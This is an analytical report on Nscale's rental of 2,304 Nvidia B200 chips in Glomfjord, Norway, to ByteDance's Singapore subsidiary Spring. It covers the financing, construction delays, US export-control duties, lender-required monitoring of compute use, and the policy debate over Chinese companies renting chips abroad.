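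Customers can sometimes leave without paying, especially if the supplier is late. Microsoft had planned to rent all of Nscale's 50-megawatt site at Loughton, with about 23,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but withdrew in October 2026 because the site lacked a power supply. Orru writes in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale U.K. data-center deal over power-supply issues* that the decision showed customers can abandon delayed projects, which threatens Nscale's revenue. This risk is greatest before a data centre opens. Once a customer's chips are running, as Spring's were by the time of the Financial Times report, the supplier has finished the work most likely to be delayed.

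If Spring did leave, Nscale could look for another tenant, but the rent might be lower because computing power gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI projects that Narvik will have computing capacity equal to 265,000 H100s by the end of 2026, at a cost of about $13,200 per H100 equivalent. A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H100, so the Glomfjord cluster cost about $26,700 per H100 equivalent, twice as much. A tenant looking for computing power in late 2026 would have little reason to pay rent based on mid-2025 prices unless newer chips were hard to get.

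The equity gives the lender some protection against this fall in value. The loan initially covered 75 per cent of the cluster's cost. With a three-year loan on the terms assumed above, Nscale would owe about $73 million after a year of payments, or 52 per cent of the original cost. The lender could then recover the full balance even if the hardware had lost nearly half its value. In practice it would get less than the hardware's value in use, because it could not resell the installation work and would have to pay to remove the equipment.

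Export controls also limit who could buy the chips from a lender. Spring would be an obvious buyer because its software already ran on them, but selling to it or any other company from a restricted country would require a US licence.

A change in the law would be harder on the lender than an ordinary departure by Spring. If the US government barred Nscale from serving Spring, or required a licence and then refused it, Spring might no longer owe the remaining rent, because contracts commonly release both sides from duties that have become illegal. Nscale would still owe the loan. Lenders often protect themselves by demanding early repayment if the main contract ends, or by requiring the parent company to add money. The Glomfjord loan also required monitoring of Spring's use of the chips, which addressed the related risk that Spring itself might break the rules.

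Under such a law, every neocloud with Chinese tenants would be looking for replacements in the same months, which could push down rents just when lenders needed them to stay steady. But other customers could rent the chips. Tom's Hardware noted in September 2026 that delays to very large data centres in the United States might send big AI companies to smaller sites such as Nscale's.

### The Microsoft and Nvidia agreements

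Within weeks of the loan, on 31 July 2025, ChatGPT's maker OpenAI agreed to be an anchor customer for a new data centre in Norway. Nscale was to build it with money from the Norwegian investment company Aker. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) gives the planned initial capacity as 230 megawatts, more than fifty times what the Glomfjord cluster draws.

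In mid-September Nscale announced agreements with Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI on AI infrastructure in the United Kingdom. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, committed to invest more than $660 million in Nscale in a deal that also included large purchases of Nvidia chips. The investment was about nineteen times the equity in the Glomfjord cluster. The site also reports that Nscale had drawn the first part of the Macquarie loan a month earlier, which would be around mid-August.

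On 22 September Nscale and its lenders replaced the June loan agreement with a complete revised version. Three days later Nscale announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Dell and Nokia. Aker led the round and contributed $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3 per cent stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). That price valued the company at about $3.1 billion. The lenders may have revised the loan because Nscale was taking on new investors and far larger projects. But companies also revise loans for routine reasons, such as a change in the delivery schedule, so the dates alone can't establish this.

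Tom's Hardware goes further and suggests that the purchase of the chips caught Nvidia's attention, and that the ByteDance deal helped Nscale win its later contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, but the evidence for this is mostly the order of events. The contract with Spring gave Nscale early income and experience, and buying, installing and renting out 2,304 Blackwell chips could have shown large customers that the new company was able to deliver. But Nscale agreed its deal with OpenAI before it drew any of the loan, if it did so in August, so it could already attract a major customer without a finished cluster. Nvidia also had its own reason to invest, since Nscale would be buying its chips.

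### Fire, leaks and 6.4 megawatts

By October 2026 the Glomfjord project was about six months late, and only 6.4 of the planned 30 megawatts were in service. The Business Times' *AI cloud firm Nscale faces investor pushback over IPO valuation* lists cooling leaks, local regulations, construction delays and a fire among the causes.

The fire broke out at a transformer in December 2025 and destroyed electrical distribution equipment. Jalopnik's *Data Center Builder Puts Construction Workers In Barge*, citing Bloomberg, attributes it to a high-voltage cable that had lain outdoors for six months before workers connected it. Futurism's *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge* (2026), citing the same report, attributes most of the delay to costly and avoidable mistakes. Workers complained of very long shifts and a lack of training. The Norwegian labour inspectorate found that some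 of Nscale's personnel records gave only a worker's first name. To catch up, Nscale wanted to bring in hundreds more workers. The village, which has about 1,000 residents, had few hotel rooms left, so Nscale rented a barge to house them.

The Russian trade site ServerNews reports a milder account from people familiar with the project. They said the fire caused no serious delay because temporary generators kept the cooling running, and that engineers fixed the leaks within weeks. They also said Nscale paid no penalties because the customer had suffered no interruption and had early warning of the delay. The site was late in both accounts, but they differ on how much the accidents contributed. People close to Nscale have reason to play down its problems because the company is about to sell shares.

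None of these reports establishes whether the delay affected Spring, partly because "30 megawatts" can refer to two facilities at Glomfjord. The former bitcoin site already had 30 megawatts, and in March 2025 Nscale announced a second building of the same size, as the title of BeBeez's *Nscale to expand Glomfjord data center in Norway with 30MW building* (2025) indicates. Baxtel lists a separate "Glomfjord 2" less than 150 metres from the original. The late project is therefore probably the new building, while the older site continued to operate.

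Spring's chips could be at either site. The cluster needs about 4 megawatts, so it would fit within the 6.4 megawatts in service at the late project. But Spring was already bringing in revenue in 2025, and Nscale could have housed the chips in prefabricated units at the older site from the start. The unnamed customer that received the warning may have been Spring or a company waiting for later chips.

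Spring's share of the site's power also depends on where its cluster was. The cluster would account for more than 60 per cent in a building with 6.4 megawatts in service, compared with a seventh at a 30-megawatt site. The higher share could make Spring the "primary" user under BIS's later reading of the 2023 ownership test, although electricity is only a rough guide to computing power.

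## What the lender required Nscale to check and monitor

Macquarie lent the money for the Glomfjord cluster on condition that Nscale monitor its customer, Spring. According to Tom's Hardware, which followed the Financial Times, this meant tracking how Spring used the chips and reporting "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might point to a breach of US export controls. Nscale also had a third party carry out due diligence on Spring and ByteDance to make sure the deal was lawful.

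The loan agreement does not name ByteDance, so the evidence for the check on the parent company comes from press reporting. If the reporting is right, Nscale knew that Spring was a ByteDance subsidiary long before the public did, and Macquarie probably knew too. The press accounts do not name the investigator, explain what would count as an anomaly, or say whether Nscale ever reported one.

### Why a bank would ask for this when the rental was legal

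The rental was legal as long as nobody involved knew of a forbidden purpose. Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued a month before Macquarie signed, a provider could need a licence if it learned that its customer was training a model for military intelligence. A contract that was lawful when signed could therefore breach export rules later.

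Lenders can also violate the EAR, because General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to finance or service goods covered by the regulations while knowing that a violation involving them has occurred or is about to occur. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) states that this applies whatever the lender's location or nationality, so it covers an Australian bank that finances chips in Norway. The law firm Paul, Weiss thought this was the first time BIS had formally indicated that it could act against banks outside the United States for breaking the export rules directly.

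BIS advised banks to investigate customers before taking them on and to keep reviewing them afterwards. It extended some of this advice to customers' customers, and Spring was a customer of Macquarie's customer, Nscale. BIS also said that a bank should refrain from further transactions with the parties if it found certain warning signs and couldn't resolve them, such as a customer's refusal to give details of its owners or of the end users. Nscale drew its loan in parts, so a warning sign that appeared after the first payment could have given Macquarie a reason to withhold the next.

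Monitoring carries a risk for the bank, because a report of suspicious use may give it the knowledge that makes further lending illegal. But a bank gains little by not asking, because BIS may infer knowledge from wilful avoidance of the facts. BIS accepts that banks generally rely on what their customers tell them about compliance, unless they have reason to doubt it, so Nscale's written duty to monitor and report gave Macquarie something to rely on.

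The bank also had a financial interest in compliance. A breach could end Spring's payments, put Nscale on the Entity List or reduce the value of the collateral. General Prohibition 10 also covers selling, transferring, buying and storing the goods (Crowell & Moring, 2024), so after a violation Macquarie might have been unable to sell the chips lawfully, even if they still worked.

### What the owner of a data centre can see

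Before the Glomfjord loan, researchers had proposed that companies renting out computing power should monitor their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrowed the idea from banking, where banks must verify who their clients are. It proposed that the US government set a threshold of computing power above which providers would have to check their customers, keep records and report any high-risk customers. It opposed a blanket ban on cloud access for Chinese companies, partly because a provider, unlike a seller, keeps control of the chips.

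For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to learn what providers could do in practice. They found that providers already had much of the useful information. The table adapts their findings to a rented cluster.

| What the operator can record | What it indicates | Do operators usually collect it? |
|---|---|---|
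| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | The most computing the customer can have done | Yes, for billing |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and when | Yes, for maintenance |
| Traffic between servers | Whether the servers are working on one job together | Yes, for maintenance |
| Traffic to and from the outside | How much data moves, when, and to which network addresses | Often |
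| Activity of each chip's processing units and memory | What kind of calculation is running | Some do |
| Code, training data and the model itself | What the work is about | No |

The billing record is the hardest of these for a customer to falsify. For Glomfjord, it would show 2,304 chips for 720 hours in a 30-day month, or about 1.66 million chip-hours. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives an upper limit on the size of any single job, even if the operator knows nothing else about it.

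Power draw also helps show how the customer uses those hours. In training, each chip works on its share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before the next round begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that power rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. Over longer periods the load is steady. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the load depends on users' requests, which arrive irregularly.

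The chips in a training run work in step, so their power use peaks at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres where, as a result, the same power supply could support only about 3 per cent more training servers, compared with about 21 per cent more servers running trained models.

Network traffic follows a similar pattern. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured the data a chip sent while training a model with 145 billion parameters, and found regular bursts separated by pauses for calculation. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), training produces medium to large flows between chips, while running a model produces small to medium messages that have to arrive quickly.

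Operators often have a separate network for traffic that leaves the cluster. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes this "north-south" traffic, which goes to storage and outside services, from the "east-west" traffic between a training job's servers. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to have heavy traffic inside the cluster and little contact with the internet. An app's users, by contrast, send questions and receive answers all day. The operator can measure these traffic patterns even if the customer encrypts the data.

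### How well the signals separate training from running a model

Researchers usually test this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings and then sorts new ones. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that had reached 95 per cent accuracy in recognising AI work across ten types of model. They doubted this was good enough, because a wrong report to a regulator could have serious consequences and real data centres run more varied work than the tests included.

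Rahman and Tajdari (2026) later reported better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including the B200. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other runs as training, so an operator that checked 1,000 non-training jobs would get about 31 false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce that number, but the operator would then miss more real training.

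These readings come through software on the server. On a bare-metal cluster, the customer controls most of that software, so the operator might need the customer's cooperation to collect them. The press accounts don't mention whether Spring had this arrangement.

An operator can measure power without access to the customer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million samples a second. Using 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which never happens when a finished model runs. They tested only one chip, so the results may not hold for other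 hardware.

Kimpson and his co-authors looked instead at the power supply of a whole site, where two meter readings a second are enough. Their method searches for the once-a-second rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings and gave false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a training run. An operator that judged each recording separately would get about three false alarms a day. The test data came from a simulation in which one job took 90 per cent of the AI load. The method also detects loads other than training that have a similar rhythm.

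None of the three studies measured a cluster of Glomfjord's size. The largest real machines in them had eight chips, the same number as one standard server. All three found some disguised training harder to recognise.

The line between training and running models is blurred even when a customer disguises nothing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the best of them, so running and training alternate within one job. A customer may also train small models on some servers while serving users from others. The precision of the calculations doesn't reliably distinguish the two either, because developers have also trained large models at low precision, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes.

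### Why the signals do not show a model's purpose or its final user

Whether Spring was training models mattered legally, because the May 2025 guidance covered only training. But the licence requirement also depended on the model's purpose, and power and traffic readings contain almost no information about that. Training a model to recognise crops in aerial photographs can require the same calculations, on the same chips and for the same time, as training one to recognise military airfields.

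The final user is equally hard to identify. An operator can see that a large file went to an address in Singapore, but not what it contained or who received a copy afterwards. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not verify these details without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hoped that "confidential computing", which runs programs in a protected part of the hardware, might eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest.

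Until then, monitoring is most useful for checking what a customer has declared. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers ask large customers what they intend to do, compare the answer with the readings, and investigate any mismatch. If Spring had said that it would only run a chatbot, and all 2,304 chips then ran in sync for three months, Nscale would have had good reason to ask questions. This would not have proved a breach, because Spring might have been training a better chatbot.

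### What US rules required of a British operator

Macquarie's conditions went further than US rules did in mid-2025.

| | Glomfjord loan | US rules for a non-US operator |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the customer and its parent | A third party did this | Recommended |
| Monitoring how the customer used the chips | Required | No general duty |
| Reporting suspicious use | Required | No general duty |
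| Refusing to train models for known weapons or military-intelligence purposes | Macquarie had its own legal reasons to insist on this | Required without a licence |

BIS had published recommendations, mostly for companies that supply chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggested that suppliers ask a cloud provider to attest that it was not giving companies from restricted countries access to chips for training. Nscale might have found such an attestation hard to sign, since it had proposed renting chips to firms such as ByteDance for training. The press accounts don't mention whether a supplier asked for one.

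BIS also listed it as a warning sign if a cloud provider could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. Read literally, this would not have applied to Spring, which is based in Singapore, though elsewhere in the guidance BIS told suppliers to look at the ultimate parent. BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. The Glomfjord site was above that size, although Spring's cluster alone was not.

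Ignoring these recommendations was not in itself an offence, but it could make it harder for an operator to defend itself later. Miller & Chevalier warned that BIS had put data-centre operators on notice about Chinese customers, and might therefore argue that an operator had known of a violation. A record of checks and monitoring would help Nscale respond to that argument.

BIS could also have attached monitoring conditions to chip export licences. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that BIS had not historically used this power over foreign cloud services, and the Glomfjord chips probably needed no licence.

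That left enforcement to the bank, Macquarie, which risked penalties if it ignored a warning but depended on Spring's rent for repayment. Macquarie could also agree with Nscale to relax the conditions. US regulations did not cover customer checks until the rule of November 2026.

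## What 2,304 B200 chips could do for ByteDance, and whether renting defeats the controls

No public document describes the work that Spring ran on the Glomfjord chips, even though Nscale had to monitor it for its lender. The best clue is Spring's listing in app stores as the developer of Trae, the coding tool, and Dola, the assistant for markets outside China. Both apps send users' requests to an AI model, so they need chips whenever people use them. A company with customers outside China also has good reason to rent computing power in Europe. But the listings show only who publishes the apps, and ByteDance could run the apps elsewhere and use Glomfjord for something else.

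ByteDance's plans for a larger rented cluster in Malaysia suggest what else it might use rented chips for. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance meant to use the Malaysian chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that ByteDance has also used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train its latest language models. Spring may have used the Glomfjord cluster for training, for running finished models, or for both.

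### The largest model the cluster could train

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of operations it takes. Over 90 days, the Glomfjord cluster could perform about

2,304 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

The 2.25 × 10^15 is the B200's dense 16-bit speed. The 0.4 is the utilisation, the share of that speed a training run achieves in practice. It is below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Forty per cent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. Training at 8-bit precision could as much as double the total.

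The research institute Epoch AI estimates how many operations went into well-known models. The table shows how long the Glomfjord data centre would need to perform the same number. The estimate for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Time needed at Glomfjord |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 117 days |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | 140 days |
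| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.3 years |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 7.6 years |

ByteDance could therefore have trained a model like its own Doubao-pro at Glomfjord in under five months. Epoch AI rates that estimate as fairly precise because it knows the model's size and the amount of training data. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

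All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 probably took far more computing to train. Grok 4's training run is still the largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs a year after Grok 4 took about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and the chips at Glomfjord would need 38 years to complete one.

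ByteDance has also moved on from Doubao-pro. The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*, citing the Financial Times, describes a model in early training that is more than three times as large as Kimi K3, the biggest model of its Chinese competitor Moonshot. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Very large models usually use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count. If ByteDance's model uses one parameter in twenty and trains on 30 trillion tokens, it needs 9 × 10^25 operations, which would take more than 16 months at Glomfjord. Neither the fraction nor the amount of training data is public, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. But the first phase of such a project normally lasts three to six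 months, so Glomfjord is an unlikely place for it.

The timing of the loan also limits how much computation Spring could have done on the cluster before the Financial Times report. Nscale seems to have drawn the first part of the loan around mid-August 2025. If the chips started work no earlier than that, they had run for at most about 400 days by 23 September 2026, long enough for 7 × 10^25 operations at the same utilisation. That would be enough to train two or three models like Doubao-pro, and is a seventh of the computation used to train Grok 4.

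A developer can use a cluster to fine-tune an existing large model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, or to test ideas on small models. This can help the developer a great deal even if it never trains a large model from scratch on the cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than to the final training of its models. Glomfjord would be well suited to this kind of work.

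### How many users it could serve

The Glomfjord cluster has the computing power of about 5,200 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's usual unit, which makes it easier to estimate how many people the cluster could serve. This figure is the cluster's total dense 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100.

The other assumptions come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part estimate in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The estimate assumes that one H100 equivalent handles about 800,000 tokens an hour for business customers. It also assumes that chips serving users are busy 55 per cent of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some capacity free for sudden peaks. On these assumptions, Glomfjord could process about 55 billion tokens a day.

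| Use | Tokens per user per day | Users served |
|---|---|---|
| A few short questions to a chatbot | 1,000 | 55 million |
| Long conversations and documents | 20,000 | 2.8 million |
| A coding tool that works through whole projects | 1 million | 55,000 |

ChinaTalk uses 1,000 tokens for casual users. The other two figures are illustrations, and a heavy user of a coding tool could exceed the last one. If Spring used the cluster only for Trae, it might have served tens of thousands of programmers. The same chips could have answered short questions for tens of millions of Dola users.

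The result depends even more on which model Spring ran. ChinaTalk estimates in the same article that 300 million casual users in China need about 1,000 H100 equivalents. That implies each H100 equivalent processes 12.5 million tokens an hour, sixteen times the rate for business customers. Smaller models that need less computing power could account for much of the gap. At the higher rate, Glomfjord could serve more than 800 million casual users. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* reports that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot in China, has over 300 million monthly users. So a cluster too small to train a leading model may still be able to run a simple one for hundreds of millions of people.

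### ByteDance's other computing

Glomfjord is small beside the other clusters ByteDance has reportedly sought abroad. Tom's Hardware describes the planned Malaysian cluster as 36,000 Blackwell chips, in 500 racks of 72, worth around $2.5 billion. That is about $69,000 per chip, compared with the $60,800 per chip Nscale raised for Glomfjord. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. The Journal's sources said that the Indonesian cluster was still under discussion, but that buyers had already made initial payments for the Malaysian hardware.

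Norway has larger AI sites. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* covers a data centre at Øvrebø, in the south, which has operated since about July 2025 and probably uses B200s. Epoch AI's estimate of its computing power is equivalent to about 22,000 of them. Epoch AI speculates that OpenAI may be the user. The site that Nscale is building near Narvik, probably for Microsoft, is due to be five times as large as the one at Øvrebø.

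| Cluster or company | Status | H100 equivalents | Multiple of Glomfjord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway (ByteDance) | In use | 5,200 | 1 |
| Indonesia (ByteDance) | Under discussion | 16,000 | 3 |
| Øvrebø, Norway (possibly OpenAI) | In use | 51,000 | 10 |
| Malaysia (ByteDance) | Planned | 82,000 | 16 |
| Narvik, Norway (probably Microsoft) | Projected for end of 2026 | 265,000 | 51 |
| All computing used by OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 330 |

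The cluster is also small next to ByteDance's spending. The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the company's capital expenditure was about $25 billion in 2025 and that in May 2026 it was discussing up to $70 billion for the year. The $140 million that Nscale raised for the Glomfjord cluster is 0.6 per cent of the 2025 figure and 0.2 per cent of the 2026 one. The comparison is rough, because Nscale bought the chips and ByteDance only pays rent, and the sources called the 2026 figure preliminary. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* cites a much lower figure from the South China Morning Post, more than 200 billion yuan for AI infrastructure. It also mentions a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, which is more than eight times the cost of the Glomfjord cluster.

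ByteDance may also be able to buy some Nvidia chips outright. In January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s, a Hopper-generation chip that calculates about as fast as the H100, for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. US licences reportedly allow each customer at most 75,000 of them (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). That many would give ByteDance fourteen times the computing power of Glomfjord, inside China. But ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders seemed to be stuck between the two governments.

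### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Several reported deals resemble the one at Glomfjord. Tan says INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia for financial and scientific AI. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted US technology through clouds in other countries.

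Estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rent vary widely because cloud companies don't publish their customers' nationalities. King's upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading US chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out and the computing that US AI laboratories use leaves about 9 million that Chinese companies could in principle rent. The deals journalists have reported add up to 670,000, which King uses as the lower limit and expects to be near the true number.

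ChinaTalk estimated the total by running many simulations, each of which drew a size for every known project from a plausible range and allowed for undiscovered ones. The middle result was about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The Glomfjord cluster is about 0.5 per cent of ChinaTalk's middle estimate and 0.8 per cent of King's lower limit.

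ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100 equivalents in total, of which more than a third are rented. By that estimate, renting gives China over 50% more computing power than it owns. This matters because Chinese developers are short of computing power. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* says the shortage is holding back Chinese AI and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as China's whole AI industry. If rented chips are left out, ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's numbers roughly agree, with about 1.8 million H100 equivalents for China and 1.7 million for OpenAI.

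A quarter of a second's delay between Norway and Beijing would hardly matter for a large training run on a cluster like Glomfjord, because the run needs little contact with the customer. The delay would matter if a company tried to split one run between distant sites. ChinaTalk cites such delays as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs. A reader who disputed this under the article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

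### The case for stopping rentals

People who want to restrict rentals argue that it makes no sense to forbid a Chinese company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over a network. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under the export controls. Tan reports that Lawler called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has given a similar warning.

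Their main concern is military. The Pentagon uses the same kind of chips in its work on automated targeting. Some weapons need chips on board or near the battlefield, but a cloud is enough for training advanced models and analysing intelligence. Another argument is that cheap access to American chips helps Chinese developers catch up with US companies and take their customers. If Chinese companies could no longer rent chips, Beijing might also concede more in negotiations for licences to buy them.

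The Glomfjord contract supports the claim that renting can be nearly as good as owning. Renters may have to share capacity and wait for an operator to finish building, according to a Tom's Hardware article on Chinese companies' talks about Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Spring's contract covered a fixed number of chips, so Spring probably didn't have to share them. While the contract lasts, those chips run as fast for Spring as they would for an owner.

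Spring would also keep any model it trained there, so if the US government later cut off the rental, it could only prevent Spring from training new ones.

### The case for allowing them

Nvidia is the most prominent defender of renting. It argues that foreign developers who use American chips become tied to American technology, and that banning them would hand the business to foreign competitors. It says the controls on sales to China have already done this. Nvidia profits from every chip a neocloud buys, but some independent analysts share part of its concern. Tan describes their fear that checks on customers would be costly enough to push data centres in other countries towards Chinese chips. For now, Chinese manufacturers have few chips to export.

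ByteDance's behaviour is weak evidence for the claim about dependence. The company rents Nvidia chips abroad, but according to The Decoder it is also increasingly turning to Chinese chips, partly because Beijing wants it to and partly to protect itself against US policy. Renting may slow that shift by giving ByteDance better chips to use in the meantime, but it has not prevented it.

The possibility of cutting a customer off is a stronger argument, and was part of Egan and Heim's case against a blanket ban. Cloud companies would have to do this, and Washington has influence over them because they depend on Nvidia. In 2024, Washington made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia's chips.

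Tan adds that the United States can use this threat only once, so banning rentals early would give up a tool that might be more useful when Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. A ban could also provoke retaliation. In 2025, the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China then restricted exports of rare earths, metals that US weapons makers need for magnets, although high US tariffs also contributed to that decision.

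Defenders also point out that rented chips are easier to watch. US law allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which might show how advanced Chinese customers' work is. This hardly applies to Glomfjord, Norway, where a British company runs the chips and monitored Spring for its lender. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres outside the United States because American agencies can collect less there.

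Tan does not fully side with either camp, but expects the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it wants to keep limiting China's AI. Much of the argument for waiting depends on the government knowing when to act, and it had little chance of knowing while no rule required cloud companies to report their Chinese customers.

### Whether a small cluster matters

Tan cites INF Tech's cluster, which is almost exactly the size of Glomfjord's, as evidence against strict controls. He argues that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The comparison with Grok 4 supports this for the largest American models, but the gap is smaller for Chinese models. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips, about nine times the number at Glomfjord, and ByteDance could have trained a model of Doubao-pro's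 size using only the Glomfjord chips.

A cluster's military value doesn't depend only on its size. A model that recognises aircraft in satellite images can be thousands of times smaller than a general chatbot, and 2,304 B200s could train many of them. Nothing reported about Spring suggests that it trained such models, but neither the cluster's small size nor the contract's legality rules that out.

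Cluster size is also a poor guide when one company rents in several places. Tan suggests that BIS could examine only clusters big enough to train a leading model, which would spare most cloud companies from applying for licences. Glomfjord would fall below such a limit. A company could rent several clusters of Glomfjord's size from different providers and use each for a separate part of its research. Tan acknowledges that customers can spread their work to hide its scale. The limit would more easily catch ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, whose 36,000 chips could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about six months, with the same assumptions about speed and utilisation.

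## How the customer was identified, September 2026

Nscale's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showed that it depended heavily on one customer and that a Singapore company called Spring was renting 2,304 B200s in Norway. The filings did not connect these two facts or mention ByteDance. On 23 September 2026, the Financial Times connected them and named ByteDance, using public records and unnamed sources.

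### The prospectus and the loan agreement

A company that plans to list its shares in the United States may send the SEC drafts of its prospectus confidentially, but must publish them before it starts marketing the shares. Nscale submitted its first draft on 17 February 2026 and amended versions in May, June and August, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). It filed the public version on 18 September.

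In the prospectus, Nscale reported 2025 revenue of $33.0 million, 73 per cent of it from a single customer that it did not name. It warned investors that losing one or a few of its top customers, or a large cut in their spending, would harm the business.

Spring's name appears in the Macquarie loan agreement, which refers to Spring's contract. Nscale attached the agreement to one of its draft filings because companies have to include certain important contracts as exhibits. US rules allow a company to black out immaterial details in an exhibit if it normally keeps them private. Nscale left Spring's name visible, though few investors would have recognised it. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance brought in nearly 75% of Nscale’s 2025 sales, the FT reports*, confirms that neither document mentions ByteDance.

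The Financial Times is also the source for the claim that Spring was the customer that accounted for 73 per cent of revenue. The two documents do not prove it. The loan agreement dates from before the end of 2025, so it cannot contain Spring's share of revenue for the full year.

### From Spring to ByteDance

The Financial Times connected Spring to ByteDance using Singapore company records and information from people close to Nscale. According to Seglsten, the records showed links between Spring and ByteDance employees. The app-store credits for Trae and Dola also suggest a connection between the two companies.

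The people close to Nscale were well placed to know who the customer was, but readers can't judge their motives because they are anonymous. The Singapore records, as Seglsten describes them, are weaker evidence than a share register naming ByteDance would be, because an employee can hold a post in a company the employer doesn't own. The app-store credits are the easiest to check, and ByteDance probably wouldn't let an outsider publish two of its AI products. The three kinds of evidence together make a strong case, because an error in one would not explain the others.

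ByteDance had acknowledged a business relationship with Nscale 17 months earlier, in its reply to the article by Arroyo and Ford about the proposed $2 billion contract. The trade site Datacenter Dynamics repeated the reply at the time. Readers of those articles already knew that ByteDance was a customer. The Financial Times added that it was the largest, and identified the subsidiary it used and the chips that subsidiary rented.

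Most of the later coverage adds little independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware and Seglsten relied on the Financial Times, while Dina also consulted the filings. On 1 December the Financial Times again described ByteDance as Nscale's largest source of revenue in 2025. According to the Hindustan Times, that article drew on internal documents as well as people familiar with the arrangements.

| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
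|---|---|---|
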